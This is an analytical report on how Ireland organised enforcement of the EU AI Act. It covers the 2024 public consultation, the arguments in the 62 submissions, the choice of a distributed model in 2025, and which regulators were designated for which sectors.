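# Ireland's 2024 consultation on national implementation of the EU AI Act

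## What the AI Act left Ireland to decide, and what the Department asked (May to July 2024)

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. It came into force on 1 August 2024 and leaves much of its enforcement to the member states. In May 2024 Ireland's Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment (the Department) asked the public how the state should organise that work, and above all whether to use one regulator or many. It received 62 submissions, according to its *Summary report of Submissions received in response to Public consultation*. The government chose many regulators on 4 March 2025, according to the lawyer Barry Scannell's *Ireland appoints its AI Act competent authorities*, and by August 2026 there were 15, according to The Irish Times (2026). A statute signed in July 2026 added a central body, the AI Office of Ireland, which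 the renamed Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment announced in *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026). The rules are the same in every EU country, so Ireland's main decision was who would apply them. That decision determines which office a company must answer to and whether anyone there understands the AI system they are reviewing.

### What there is to enforce

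The Act bans a short list of AI practices and places heavy obligations on "high-risk" systems. Some other systems carry lighter transparency duties. Providers of generative AI, for example, must mark its output. For most of the rest, the Act relies on voluntary codes of conduct. General-purpose AI models, the large models on which chatbots and many other products run, have separate obligations. The European Commission enforces these, as the Department's *Public Consultation on National Implementation of EU Harmonised Rules on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) noted, so Ireland could not assign that role to a national authority.

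The choice of national regulator matters most for high-risk systems. A system can be classed as high-risk in two ways, one of which is through EU product law. Annex I of the Act lists older EU product laws. In the Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the text to which the Department's paper linked, Section A of that list has twelve entries, including the laws on toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products, or a safety component of one, and the product law requires a third-party assessment. Diagnostic software that a hospital buys as a medical device is a typical case. Section B covers vehicles, marine equipment, railways and aviation. Those sectors mostly stay under their own laws, which the EU is to adapt over time, so an Irish AI regulator would have little to do there.

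A system can also be high-risk because of how it is used. Annex III lists purposes that make a system high-risk whatever product it is part of: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. A program that ranks job applicants is high-risk because of what employers do with it, although no product-safety law covers it. A provider (roughly, whoever develops a system and puts it on the market) can avoid this classification if it concludes that a listed system poses no significant risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law, explains that the provider must then document that assessment and that national authorities can ask to see it.

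The Department described regulating high-risk systems in two stages, with certification before they reach the market and surveillance once they are in use. That outline is fair, but "certification" suggests more outside scrutiny than the Act provides. State-approved independent testing organisations, which the Act calls notified bodies, assess certain AI systems in Annex I products, but among the Annex III uses they have a role only in biometrics. A company that sells software for hiring or for marking exams checks its own compliance before sale, so a surveillance authority may be the first outsider to examine the system. Outside scrutiny of these uses therefore depends heavily on which body is the surveillance authority and what it can do.

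### The authorities that Article 70 requires

*Article 70*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires every state to have at least one notifying authority and at least one market surveillance authority. Together these are its national competent authorities.

A notifying authority assesses and designates the certifiers, then monitors them, according to the legal definition that artificialintelligenceact.eu inserts into its *Article 70*. A market surveillance authority oversees the AI systems and the companies behind them. It has a right to the documentation of a high-risk system and to the data sets the provider used to train and test it. It can obtain the source code only if it needs the code to judge compliance and has exhausted the other ways of checking or found them insufficient.

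Each state must also make one of its market surveillance authorities the single point of contact. According to a recital (an explanatory paragraph before the articles) on artificialintelligenceact.eu, this is meant to give the public, other member states and the EU institutions one body to approach. Article 70 does not give that authority power to direct the others, so a state that wants somebody to lead its regulators must arrange that itself.

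Article 70 lets a state give the tasks to one authority or to several, according to its organisational needs, and the recital allows it to appoint any kind of public entity. The article is much stricter about independence and resources. The authorities must act impartially, and they must have enough permanently available staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and product risks, among other subjects. States must review those resources every year and report on them to the Commission every two years. A country with several authorities has to assemble that mix of skills in each one or work out how to share it.

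The deadline for naming the authorities was 2 August 2025. It follows from Article 113, under which the Act's chapter on governance applies from 12 months after entry into force. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* gives the calendar date. Article 70 sets the same date for publishing contact details and for the first report on resources, but does not explicitly set it for naming the authorities.

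### How far Article 74 had already narrowed the choice

*Article 74*, in the same European Commission online edition, takes away much of the freedom that Article 70 appears to give Ireland in arranging its regulators. It specifies the market surveillance authority for three areas.

| Area | Default authority | Room to depart from it |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI in products under Annex I, Section A (paragraph 3) | The authority that already polices the product under its own safety law | Another relevant authority "in appropriate circumstances", if the state ensures coordination with the sector's own authorities |
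| High-risk AI that regulated financial institutions sell or use in direct connection with financial services (paragraphs 6 and 7) | The institution's financial supervisor | Another relevant authority "in appropriate circumstances", if the state ensures coordination |
| High-risk AI for law enforcement, border management, justice and democratic processes (paragraph 8) | The data protection authority | Only a body that the state designates under the conditions EU law sets for supervisors of police data |
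| Other Annex III uses, such as hiring and education | None | The state chooses |

In Ireland the rule on finance points to the Central Bank of Ireland, and the rule on law enforcement points to the Data Protection Commission.

The finance rule depends on how a firm uses AI. The Central Bank is the default authority when a bank uses AI to score loan applicants, but not when the same bank uses it to sort job applicants, because that use is not linked to a financial service. One company could therefore answer to two authorities under the Act, even before a government had made any choices.

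Paragraph 8 gives states the least choice of the three, because it has no exception for "appropriate circumstances". A state that does not want its data protection authority in the role must find or create a body that satisfies Articles 41 to 44 of Directive (EU) 2016/680, the EU's data protection law for police and criminal justice. Those articles are largely about independence. Market surveillance also may not interfere with judicial authorities when they act in their judicial capacity.

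The text of the Act still allowed Ireland to choose a single AI regulator. Ireland would have had to invoke the exceptions for products and finance, and to make the new body as independent as paragraph 8 requires. It is difficult to judge how hard this would have been, because Article 74 does not define "appropriate circumstances". The gain would have been smaller than it looks, because both exceptions oblige the state to ensure coordination, and paragraph 10 adds a general duty to help the AI authorities coordinate with whoever supervises related EU law. A central regulator would still have had to coordinate with the bodies that oversee lifts, medical devices and banks.

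So the Act leaned towards a distributed arrangement before Ireland's consultation began. The only questions it left fully open were who would supervise the remaining Annex III uses, the banned practices and the transparency duties, who would be the notifying authority and the single point of contact, and how all of these bodies would work together.

### The consultation paper of 21 May 2024

The Department published its six-page paper on 21 May 2024, the day the EU formally adopted the Act. The Department invited submissions by email until 5pm on 16 July, eight weeks later, and asked respondents to give reasons and, where they could, supporting material. It said it would publish every submission, and told respondents to put anything confidential in a separate annex. In June the minister of state responsible, Dara Calleary, encouraged people to take part. In the Department's *Minister Calleary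 urges public and businesses to have their say on AI* (2024), he described the aim as finding "the most efficient and effective structure" for implementing the Act.

EU regulations apply directly, and the paper stated that, to keep the rules uniform, member states "will not have discretion in relation to the interpretation" of the provisions on AI systems, their providers or their deployers (the organisations that use them). Ireland therefore could not widen or narrow the high-risk category, for example, in response to submissions. It could still make decisions about supervision and enforcement, and the Department was already considering options for these with other departments and public authorities.

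The consultation paper's first question was about how to configure the authorities. The paper set out a range from a centralised model, in which one authority enforces the Act in every sector, to a distributed one, in which existing regulators each enforce it in their own. It gave one example of the trade-offs: a distributed approach may offer better access to sectoral expertise but may be harder to coordinate. Both claims are plausible. A medical-device regulator already knows how devices injure patients, while a new central office would have to learn. But a company that sells one AI system to hospitals, banks and employers could get three different interpretations of the same article from three regulators. The example leaves out expertise in AI itself, which Article 70 requires in addition to sectoral expertise.

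In this question, the Department asked what "considerations" it should have regard to, not which model respondents preferred, so the submissions cannot simply be counted as votes. The paper also never mentions Article 74. A respondent who had read the paper but not the Act would have thought all the models were equally available, and would not have known that finance, law enforcement and a long list of products already had default authorities.

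The Department then asked about "synergies" between the AI Act and other EU regulations on digital markets, services and infrastructure, without naming those regulations. The question bears on the choice of authorities because a regulator that already enforces a related law is an obvious candidate to enforce the AI Act. Regulators could also duplicate each other's work. An AI system that processes personal data can fall under both the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), so its provider could face two investigations.

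The third question was about Ireland as a digital economy. *Harnessing Digital*, the government's digital framework, calls for the country to be a "centre of regulatory excellence" in Europe, and Ireland belongs to the D9+ Group, an informal alliance of digital ministers from EU states that consider themselves frontrunners. The Department asked how implementing the Act could bring in investment and speed up innovation, and what excellence in AI regulation would look like. It also pointed out that the Act requires support for innovation with small companies and start-ups in mind.

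The last of the four questions concerned the national AI strategy, *AI - Here for Good*, which looks at AI under the headings of public trust, economic and societal benefit, and "enablers". The Department asked how implementing the Act could advance each of these while Ireland met its legal obligations.

Half of the questions concerned what enforcement might do for the economy or for existing government strategy. None covered how a person harmed by an AI system would complain, or to whom. Respondents could still raise this, because the paper ended with an invitation to comment on anything outside its questions.

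### The timetable, and a date the paper got wrong

The Department called the schedule for member states "demanding", a word that the Law Society Gazette repeated in *Views sought on how to implement AI Act* (2024). The bans would apply six months after the Act entered into force. States had 12 months to name their authorities and put penalties in place. By 24 months, the authorities had to be fully operational and each state needed at least one regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting where companies can test AI systems. The consultation paper gave June 2024 as the expected date of entry into force, but the Act entered into force on 1 August, which put these deadlines at 2 February 2025, 2 August 2025 and 2 August 2026.

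The paper said that the provisions on high-risk systems "apply from 36 months", which is true of only some of them. Article 113 sets 24 months as the general rule and allows 36 months only for Article 6(1) and the corresponding obligations, which cover AI in Annex I products. The original dates were therefore 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in Annex I products. The paper gave the later date for both, although it linked to the text that contains the correct rule.

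The slip made no difference to manufacturers of medical devices, but it wrongly implied that employers, schools and lenders had an extra year to comply. It also obscured the fact that the state's new authorities would have no time to practise before the rules for hiring and education, two of the areas where the Act left Ireland free to choose the regulator, took effect. Those rules were due to apply on the same day that the authorities had to be fully operational. The EU has since moved both dates, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, and one reason it gave was that member states had been late in setting up their authorities.

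## What the 62 submissions argued (July to November 2024)

Businesses and the firms that advise them sent half of the 62 submissions. The Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment named every respondent in an annex to its summary report but did not count them by type. A count by type follows.

| Type of respondent | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 15 | IBM, Microsoft, Mastercard, An Post |
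| Trade bodies and copyright organisations | 13 | IBEC, American Chamber of Commerce Ireland, Irish Recorded Music Association |
| Professional services firms | 3 | EY, KPMG Law, PwC |
| Professional bodies | 4 | Law Society, Chartered Accountants Ireland |
| Regulators and other state bodies | 7 | Central Bank, ComReg, Health and Safety Authority |
| Research and innovation centres | 6 | ADAPT, CeADAR, UCD Centre for Digital Policy |
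| Trade unions | 3 | Irish Congress of Trade Unions, SIPTU, Financial Services Union |
| Rights and civil society groups | 3 | Irish Council for Civil Liberties |
| Political parties | 1 | Social Democrats |
| Individuals | 7 | |

Some of these classifications are debatable. An Post, the postal company, is state-owned, and the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission is a state body whose job is to defend rights.

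The annex does not list several regulators that later became authorities under the Act, including the Data Protection Commission and the Health Products Regulatory Authority, which regulates medical devices. The Department was also consulting public authorities directly, so these regulators may have given their views that way.

The submissions vary too much to count each as one vote. Eamonn Boyle, a member of the public, wrote one sentence, about jobs. Jim Egan of the company Ferrumar sent an opinion article about AI "lab monsters". Health Tech Ireland sent a position paper that a European trade association had written two months before the consultation opened. IBEC, the business lobby group, sent 30 pages.

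### The case for one regulator

ComReg, the communications regulator, made the most detailed argument for a centralised model, although it would have gained powers under a distributed one. It already regulates the safety of radio equipment, so Article 74 makes it the default authority for high-risk AI in those products. ComReg asked the state to use the exception in that article and give the work to a central body, either a new agency or an existing one with a larger remit. The same body would also oversee the Annex III uses for which the Act does not specify an authority, and ComReg would help when asked.

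ComReg expected few cases in which AI was a safety component of radio equipment. It argued that its specialists would therefore be idle much of the time, learn little, and have to work out the procedure afresh for each case, while a central body that handled every sector would keep them busy. This argument depends on there being few cases, but ComReg conceded that a European Commission guidance paper from June 2024 could add many, because it would make every AI-based security feature in radio equipment high-risk. ComReg did not change its conclusion.

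ComReg's other arguments do not depend on the number of cases. It said that several authorities would compete for the same few AI specialists, and that each might apply the Act differently. It also objected to a compromise in which one authority would employ the experts and lend them to the others, which it said the Department had suggested. It doubted that borrowed staff would meet the Act's requirements on resources, and it foresaw problems with the authorities' independence and with confidential documents.

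The Health and Safety Authority, which polices products including machinery, lifts and pressure equipment, reached the same conclusion. It wrote that its inspectors had no expertise in AI and could not judge whether a system complied. It proposed to refer any relevant products it came across to a central authority.

ComReg and the Health and Safety Authority both had an interest in avoiding extra work, and ComReg warned that it might need a new levy to fund it. Even so, the Health and Safety Authority is best placed to judge what its inspectors can do. The usual argument for a distributed model is that sector regulators have the expertise, but these two told the Department that they had only part of it.

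Businesses that favoured a single regulator mostly wanted one place to go for answers. Chartered Accountants Ireland said small companies would need guidance and a clear point of contact. It quoted EU estimates that compliance for an average high-risk system would cost €6,000 to €7,000, plus €5,000 to €8,000 a year. EY said technology companies increasingly work across sectors, including health, and should each answer to one authority. Fexco, a financial services company, warned that some uses of AI may fall outside every existing regulator's remit. Brightbeam, an AI consultancy, wanted one central authority that would take advice from industry groups. EY and the data company Derilinx recommended a single regulator only for the early years, and Derilinx accepted that Ireland might later need a more complicated arrangement.

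Several of these respondents cited the Data Protection Commission, which enforces the GDPR in every sector, as proof that a central regulator works. The comparison is weaker than they suggested because the AI Act, unlike data protection law, comes with a list of product regulators already in place. Genesys, a software company that also wanted a central authority, said that privacy enforcement in Ireland had been slow because the authorities could focus only on "the big players". Its main complaint about the GDPR was that regulators in different countries interpret it differently, a problem that a single Irish AI regulator would not solve.

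### The case for sector regulators

The Central Bank of Ireland asked to be the market surveillance authority for the financial sector, the role that the Act gives it by default. It argued that the risk of an AI system depends on its context, and that financial law already covers the activities that the Act treats as high-risk, such as assessing whether someone can repay a loan. The bank also belongs to the European systems that supervise banks and insurers, and can use them to coordinate with its counterparts abroad. It said that whoever coordinated the Irish authorities should not affect the decisions of the supervisor responsible. It also asked for legal "gateways" so that authorities bound by confidentiality rules could share information.

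The Central Bank's submission covered only finance, which ComReg had left out of its proposed central remit, so the two conflict less than they appear to. The Department could have satisfied both by letting the Central Bank supervise AI in lending and assigning radio equipment and lifts to a new agency.

Shona D'Arcy of EIT Health, a health innovation network, preferred sector regulators because health technology needs specialist knowledge and closer oversight than most fields, and because a central body might hold up lower-risk products. An unsigned answer, which appears in the file where the Fintech and Payments Association of Ireland's should be, argued that AI will change quickly and that regulators will keep up better if each builds skills in its own field. Erin Khoo, who wrote as a resident of Ireland, feared that a central authority would impose one approach on every industry and hurt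 start-ups that cannot afford compliance staff.

Supporters of a central authority answered the point about expertise. EY thought that the authority could publish guidelines for each sector, and ComReg wanted it to have a right to call on sector regulators for help. Both ideas would bring in sector knowledge, but only when the authority realised that it was needed. A lift inspector who sees the product in use may notice a problem that a central office would not think to ask about. The Health and Safety Authority's offer to report what its inspectors found would partly fill that gap.

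Coimisiún na Meán, the media regulator, did not choose between a central body and existing regulators. It accepted that a central body would be more agile and would reduce competition for staff, and that existing regulators would bring relationships and knowledge of their sectors. It advised the Department to consider how well each regulator's remit matched the Act's categories and whether each regulator had a record of taking on new work quickly. Coimisiún na Meán itself did well on the second test, having grown from about 40 staff to more than 160 since March 2023. That growth suggests that an Irish regulator can hire fast when it has the money, although media and online safety staff may be easier to find than people who can audit an AI model.

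### What "hybrid" meant

Three respondents called their own proposals "hybrid", but they did not all mean the same thing. The American Chamber of Commerce Ireland, which represents US companies, suggested a "hub-and-spoke" arrangement with one market surveillance authority and one notifying authority. Each would consult sector bodies but make the decisions itself, which is very close to what ComReg called centralised.

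IBM wanted sector authorities to keep their specialised expertise while a central AI authority "delivers" the Act's oversight and enforcement. IBEC described one version of its hybrid in almost the same words, except that its central authority "coordinates" oversight and enforcement. Under IBM's wording, the central authority could order a company to withdraw a product, whereas under IBEC's that power would probably belong to the sector regulator, though IBEC did not say so explicitly.

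IBEC also offered a second version, in which an existing body would be the only market surveillance authority. That body would form teams of legal, technical and sector experts for particular cases, and would consult the Data Protection Commission or the Central Bank on cases in their fields. In its main text, IBEC instead divided the work by subject. Central experts would handle technical questions common to all sectors, such as bias and model training, and sector regulators would handle the rest. Its list of central tasks included compliance with the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission is responsible for enforcing.

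Some proposals fit the label just as well without using it. The fintech association recommended a sectoral approach with a central structure for passing knowledge between regulators, and perhaps shared services. Khoo wanted largely autonomous sector bodies and a "light-touch central office" for sharing information and setting broad policy.

| Respondent | Its own label | Who would enforce | Role of the others |
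|---|---|---|---|
| ComReg | Centralised | Central authority, except where the Act names another body | Sector regulators assist on request |
| American Chamber | Hybrid | One market surveillance authority | Sector bodies advise |
| IBM | Hybrid | Central AI authority | Sector authorities supply expertise |
| IBEC, first version | Hybrid | Probably sector authorities | Central authority coordinates and builds AI expertise |
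| IBEC, second version | Hybrid | One existing authority | Sector bodies advise |
| Fintech association | Sectoral | Sector regulators | Central body spreads knowledge |
| Khoo | Federated | Sector bodies | Central office shares information |

### What else respondents asked for

Respondents most often asked for money and skilled staff, whichever model they preferred. ComReg quoted the European Commission's estimate that supervision would take between one and 25 full-time staff per country. It thought Ireland would need far more because many large technology companies have their European base there. It also thought public pay scales were too low to attract the staff Ireland would need. The American Chamber wanted the government to earmark funds and publish how it allocated them.

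Two business groups, the American Chamber and IBEC, also asked for statutory duties requiring regulators to consider innovation, growth and competitiveness. IBEC warned against "gold-plating", meaning national rules that go further than the EU's. The company Genesys, however, thought the underlying aim should remain the protection of rights and freedoms.

The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission concentrated on Article 77 of the Act, which the consultation paper had not raised. The article lets certain public bodies demand documents about high-risk systems to protect fundamental rights. The commission addressed those bodies' role, powers and funding, how they would work with the market surveillance authorities, and how much human rights expertise those authorities would need. That expertise matters under any of the models, because a regulator of lifts or radio equipment has little reason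 to employ specialists in discrimination.

Some respondents also asked how people would complain. European Movement Ireland, a group that promotes engagement with the EU, wanted clear and accessible ways for people to seek redress when an AI system harms them or violates their rights. Fexco said that having many regulators would, among other things, make it harder to complain. For example, a rejected job applicant may not know which authority covers the software used in the decision.

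The Financial Services Union cited its own survey, in which more than half of finance employees did not know whether their employer monitored their computers. It asked for human oversight of decisions, training, and negotiation with unions over how AI changes jobs. CIPD Ireland, the professional body for human resources, wanted regular bias audits and humans in charge of decisions about people. Neither said which authority should police AI in hiring and management, although the Act had left that choice entirely to the state.

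Respondents disagreed about how much the AI Act has in common with other EU laws. Coimisiún na Meán saw many links with the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. For example, some services will have to assess risks to fundamental rights under both laws, and supervisors could share what they learn. The Central Bank saw limited overlap with recent financial laws, because those laws cover particular activities while the AI Act applies a product safety approach to AI across all sectors. It was also unsure who would oversee companies that supply AI to banks, because the EU's law on digital resilience in finance covers some of them too. The American Chamber wanted a procedure to keep AI and data protection regulators consistent. Khoo opposed linking the regimes more closely, arguing that more complicated rules favour companies with large legal departments.

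Regulatory sandboxes caused little argument. The American Chamber, Chambers Ireland, IBEC and IBM all wanted one earlier than the Act required. Fexco suggested separate sandboxes for fields such as health and finance, and joint ones with other countries in the D9+ group. The Central Bank was about to start its own innovation sandbox, open to AI projects that fitted its themes.

Submissions also raised copyright, and three of the 13 trade bodies and copyright organisations represent music or publishing rights. Coimisiún na Meán mentioned the unauthorised use of journalists' and artists' work to train AI models. The UCD Centre for Digital Policy (2024), a research centre at University College Dublin, asked for sustainability measures as AI expands and for a wider range of people to have a say about its risks. According to the Department's summary, respondents also called for AI tools and resources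 in Irish.

### The Department's summary, and what it leaves out

The Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment reported "no clear consensus" on the choice of model. It said many respondents had suggested a hybrid, with a central coordinating body working with sector authorities. It gave no numbers and did not say who held which view.

The first finding fits well with 27 submissions in the opening part of the Department's file, from the American Chamber's to IBM's. The second is harder to confirm. Eight of the 27 wanted a central authority: Brightbeam, Chartered Accountants Ireland, ComReg, Derilinx, EY, Fexco, Genesys and the Health and Safety Authority. Three proposed what they called a hybrid. Four wanted sector regulators in charge, although one of them, the Central Bank, spoke only for its own sector. The energy company Energia suggested "a centralised or federated approach", and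 the other 11 expressed no clear preference.

The number of hybrid proposals depends on the definition. It rises to five if those from the fintech association and Khoo are included, and higher still if every proposal for a central authority that would consult sector bodies counts. The other 35 submissions, including those from Microsoft, SIPTU and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, could also have shifted the balance, so these 27 do not prove the Department wrong.

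The summary gives no counts, so readers cannot tell whether "many" means a dozen respondents or 40, or whether companies and unions wanted the same thing. Counts alone would not fully show how much support a view had, because a lobby group with many members would count the same as one person, and IBM's and IBEC's descriptions are so alike that they may share a source.

The more serious omission is that the summary did not distinguish coordination from enforcement. A "central coordinating body" fits what the fintech association wanted, but the American Chamber and IBM proposed a central authority that would enforce the Act itself. Of the 27 respondents, 16 expressed a preference, and ten of those wanted most or all enforcement in one place. A minister who read only the summary could reasonably have concluded that a group of sector regulators with a coordinator would satisfy most people. The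 Department also did not mention that ComReg and the Health and Safety Authority, two of the regulators in line for the work, had asked it to choose somebody else.

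## The distributed model and the first designations (late 2024 to September 2025)

Ireland's first decision under the AI Act did not depend on whether it would have one regulator or many. By 2 November 2024, every member state had to list the public bodies that already protect fundamental rights and might need information about high-risk AI. Dara Calleary, the minister of state, published Ireland's list of nine just before the deadline, in the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Minister Calleary announces key milestone in the implementation of the EU regulation*:

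- An Coimisiún Toghcháin (the electoral commission)
- Coimisiún na Meán (the media regulator)
- Data Protection Commission
- Environmental Protection Agency
- Financial Services and Pensions Ombudsman
- Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission
- Ombudsman
- Ombudsman for Children
- Ombudsman for the Defence Forces

Article 77 gives these bodies access to documents but no direct control over AI systems. For example, if the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission suspects that a recruitment program discriminates against women, it can demand the documents that the Act obliges the provider and the employer to keep, and it must tell the market surveillance authority about the request. If the documents do not settle the matter, it can ask that authority to test the system (Pinto, 2025, *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*). Scannell wrote that the nine bodies can conduct technical assessments themselves,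 which overstates their role. The commission cannot use the AI Act to fine the provider or take the program off the market.

The Department stressed that the nine were not competent authorities and would have no new duties, only extra powers for their existing work from 2 August 2026. The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission had raised both funding and powers in its submission, but Calleary's announcement covered only powers. The arrangement needed a market surveillance authority to carry out the tests, and in late 2024 Ireland had none.

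### The decision of 4 March 2025

On 4 March 2025 the government accepted a recommendation from Peter Burke, the Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, to adopt the distributed model. His department's *Ministers Burke and Smyth welcome government approval of roadmap* (2025) listed eight authorities: the Central Bank, ComReg, the Commission for Railway Regulation, the Competition and Consumer Protection Commission, the Data Protection Commission, the Health and Safety Authority, the Health Products Regulatory Authority and the Marine Survey Office of the Department of Transport.

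The main reason the Department gave was the "deep knowledge and expertise" of existing regulators. Burke said Ireland would benefit from AI only if people trusted it, and promised "efficient and well-resourced" implementation that would protect people while encouraging innovation. Niamh Smyth, the minister of state for AI, argued that using existing regulators would make compliance easier for businesses. She also linked the decision to attracting investment and to the government's aim of making Ireland an EU centre of expertise in digital regulation. Neither minister mentioned the consultation in these statements.

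Smyth's claim about compliance is true for some businesses. A manufacturer of heart monitors already deals with the Health Products Regulatory Authority and can now take its AI questions there too. A software company that sells across sectors gains much less, as several consultation respondents had pointed out.

All eight bodies were already the default authorities under Article 74, six of them for Annex I products. The government had therefore declined to use the Act's exceptions. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *General Scheme of the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026), an outline of later legislation, confirmed this for the product authorities. The Central Bank got the role it had requested. ComReg and the Health and Safety Authority were also given roles, although they had asked the Department to give the work to a central body.

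The government said it would later name more authorities and a "lead regulator" to coordinate enforcement and provide some centralised functions. It did not say whether the lead regulator would be a new or existing body, or whether it could overrule the other authorities.

It also did not specify who would enforce the Act's bans, which had applied since 2 February. Kris Shrishak raised this with Burke on 3 July in the Irish Council for Civil Liberties' letter *Market Surveillance Authorities for Prohibitions under the EU AI Act* (2025). The council said it had material indicating that TikTok's recommender systems harm children in ways that breach two of the bans, but it could not file a complaint until the state decided who should receive it. That objection holds even if the case against TikTok is weak. Shrishak also pointed out that no authority was responsible for specific Annex III uses,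 and doubted that the eight bodies had enough resources.

The government made a second decision on 22 July, according to Mondaq's *Irish Government Publishes General Scheme of AI Bill*. It agreed on five more authorities and decided that the coordinator would be a new body, which became the AI Office of Ireland.

### The Designation Regulations of 25 July 2025

Burke signed the Designation Regulations three days later. The Irish Statute Book's *European Union (Artificial Intelligence) (Designation) Regulations 2025* (2025) consists of six short provisions and a schedule. The first two contain the title and definitions, and the other four assign the work:

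- **Regulation 3** makes the Minister for Enterprise a national competent authority. It also does this for the bodies in the schedule, each for particular product laws in Section A of Annex I.
- **Regulation 4** makes the Central Bank the market surveillance authority for Article 74(6), on financial services, and the Data Protection Commission the one for Article 74(8), on law enforcement, borders, justice and democratic processes.
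- **Regulation 5** divides the twelve product laws among four notifying authorities.
- **Regulation 6** makes the Minister for Enterprise the single point of contact.

*EU AI Act Update*, a guide by the law firm Bird & Bird, listed the ten authorities and their roles. The table combines that list with the product laws in the General Scheme and the text of Regulation 5.

| Authority | Supervises AI in | Approves and monitors certifiers for |
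|---|---|---|
| Health and Safety Authority | Machinery, lifts, pressure equipment, equipment for explosive atmospheres, protective equipment and gas appliances for workplaces | None |
| Competition and Consumer Protection Commission | Toys, protective equipment and gas appliances for consumers | None |
| ComReg | Radio equipment | Radio equipment |
| Health Products Regulatory Authority | Medical devices, including diagnostic tests | The same products |
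| Marine Survey Office | Recreational boats and personal watercraft | None |
| Commission for Railway Regulation | Cableways | None |
| Central Bank | Regulated financial services | None |
| Data Protection Commission | Law enforcement, borders, justice and democratic processes | None |
| Minister for Enterprise | No sector | Machinery, toys, lifts, pressure equipment, equipment for explosive atmospheres, protective equipment, gas appliances |
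| Minister for Transport | No sector | Recreational boats, personal watercraft, cableways |

Some of these authorities have much narrower remits than their names suggest. Scannell had expected the Commission for Railway Regulation to supervise AI in railway systems, but the July instrument made it responsible only for cableways, such as cable cars. Trains fall under Section B of Annex I rather than Section A. The Marine Survey Office likewise became responsible for pleasure boats and jet skis, not commercial shipping. Bird & Bird listed the railway commission as a notifying authority too, but Regulation 5 gives that role for cableways to the Minister for Transport.

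The four notifying authorities cover only Annex I products, so the July instrument gave nobody the job of approving certifiers for biometrics.

Article 70(2) requires the single point of contact to be a market surveillance authority, but the instrument calls the Minister, who held that role, only a "national competent authority" and a notifying authority. This seems to have had no practical effect, because the European Commission still listed the Minister as Ireland's contact. The General Scheme avoided the problem for the future AI Office by making it a market surveillance authority with no sector of its own.

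### Fifteen authorities announced, ten in law

On 16 September 2025, Burke announced in the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Ireland leads the way in EU AI regulation* (2025) that Ireland had designated 15 national competent authorities. These were the eight bodies chosen in March, the two ministers added by the July instrument, and five new authorities. The General Scheme later set out the intended roles of the five new authorities.

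| Authority added in September | Intended remit |
|---|---|
| Coimisiún na Meán | Transparency duties and some of the bans, for online platforms and broadcasting |
| Commission for Regulation of Utilities | Supply of water, gas, heating and electricity |
| Health Service Executive | Essential public health services and emergency triage |
| National Transport Authority | Road traffic |
| Workplace Relations Commission | Employment, and the ban on inferring emotions at work |

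These five had no legal status as AI authorities when Burke made the announcement. *Ireland Adopts Distributed Model for AI Oversight*, by the law firm Matheson, separated them from the ten in the July instrument and reported that the government was still working on an amendment to designate them. The General Scheme also described that amendment as unfinished. Yet the Government of Ireland's public information page, *EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act* (2026), counted all 15 as "currently designated" in February 2026. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *European Union (Artificial Intelligence) (Designation) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026) made the amendment later that year.

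The five additions are important because they cover much of what the Act had left to Ireland. Ireland had almost no choice of regulator for the March list, but it did choose to give hiring to an employment body and road traffic to a transport body. Under the General Scheme, the Central Bank and the Data Protection Commission would also be responsible for parts of the bans, and ComReg for digital infrastructure. The scheme did not name education, which may fall within the unspecified "certain parts" of Annex III intended for the Data Protection Commission.

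The choice of the Health Service Executive is open to question because it runs Ireland's public health services and could end up supervising triage systems that its own staff use. Article 70 requires authorities to act impartially, and the Department did not explain how the executive would separate the two roles.

Even the ten authorities with legal status had uncertain powers. According to the European Commission's *EU rules on governance start to apply* (2025), states had to "designate and empower" their authorities and set penalties by 2 August 2025. Ireland had designated authorities but had not legislated for penalties. Matheson doubted that the authorities could enforce the Act before a new statute, expected by August 2026, though it thought people could bring civil cases over the bans in the meantime. Kroet's *Ireland appoints 15 authorities to check on businesses’ AI Act compliance*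 (2025) reported that the government said Ireland was among the few states "fully ready to enforce" the rules. The Department's own announcement said only that Ireland had designated its authorities.

### Four cases under the 2025 rules

The July instrument works best for products. For example, a toy robot that uses AI to avoid hitting a child is high-risk if toy-safety law requires a third-party assessment. The Competition and Consumer Protection Commission then supervises it, and the Minister for Enterprise approves the organisations that may certify it. If the robot has Wi-Fi, ComReg may also be responsible for the AI in its radio equipment. A robot that exploited a child's age and caused serious harm could break one of the Act's bans, but in 2025 no Irish authority was responsible for enforcing that ban.

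A bank's credit-scoring system is the most straightforward case. Assessing a person's creditworthiness is a high-risk use under Annex III, and the bank uses the system directly in a financial service, so Regulation 4 makes the Central Bank responsible. The system needs no outside certification, so the notifying authorities have no role. Article 74(6) would not cover a company outside financial regulation that uses similar software to decide which customers may pay in instalments, and the July instrument did not assign that case to any authority.

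Police use of facial recognition to search recorded footage for a suspect is high-risk under the AI Act, and Regulation 4 assigns it to the Data Protection Commission. Scanning a crowd in real time is banned except in limited circumstances. The July instrument did not put the commission in charge of enforcing that ban, because Article 74(8) concerns high-risk systems. The General Scheme later proposed making it responsible for enforcing parts of the bans. Under the Act, the commission could therefore supervise searches of recorded footage in 2025 but had no clear authority over real-time scanning, which is more intrusive. Data protection law still applied to both.

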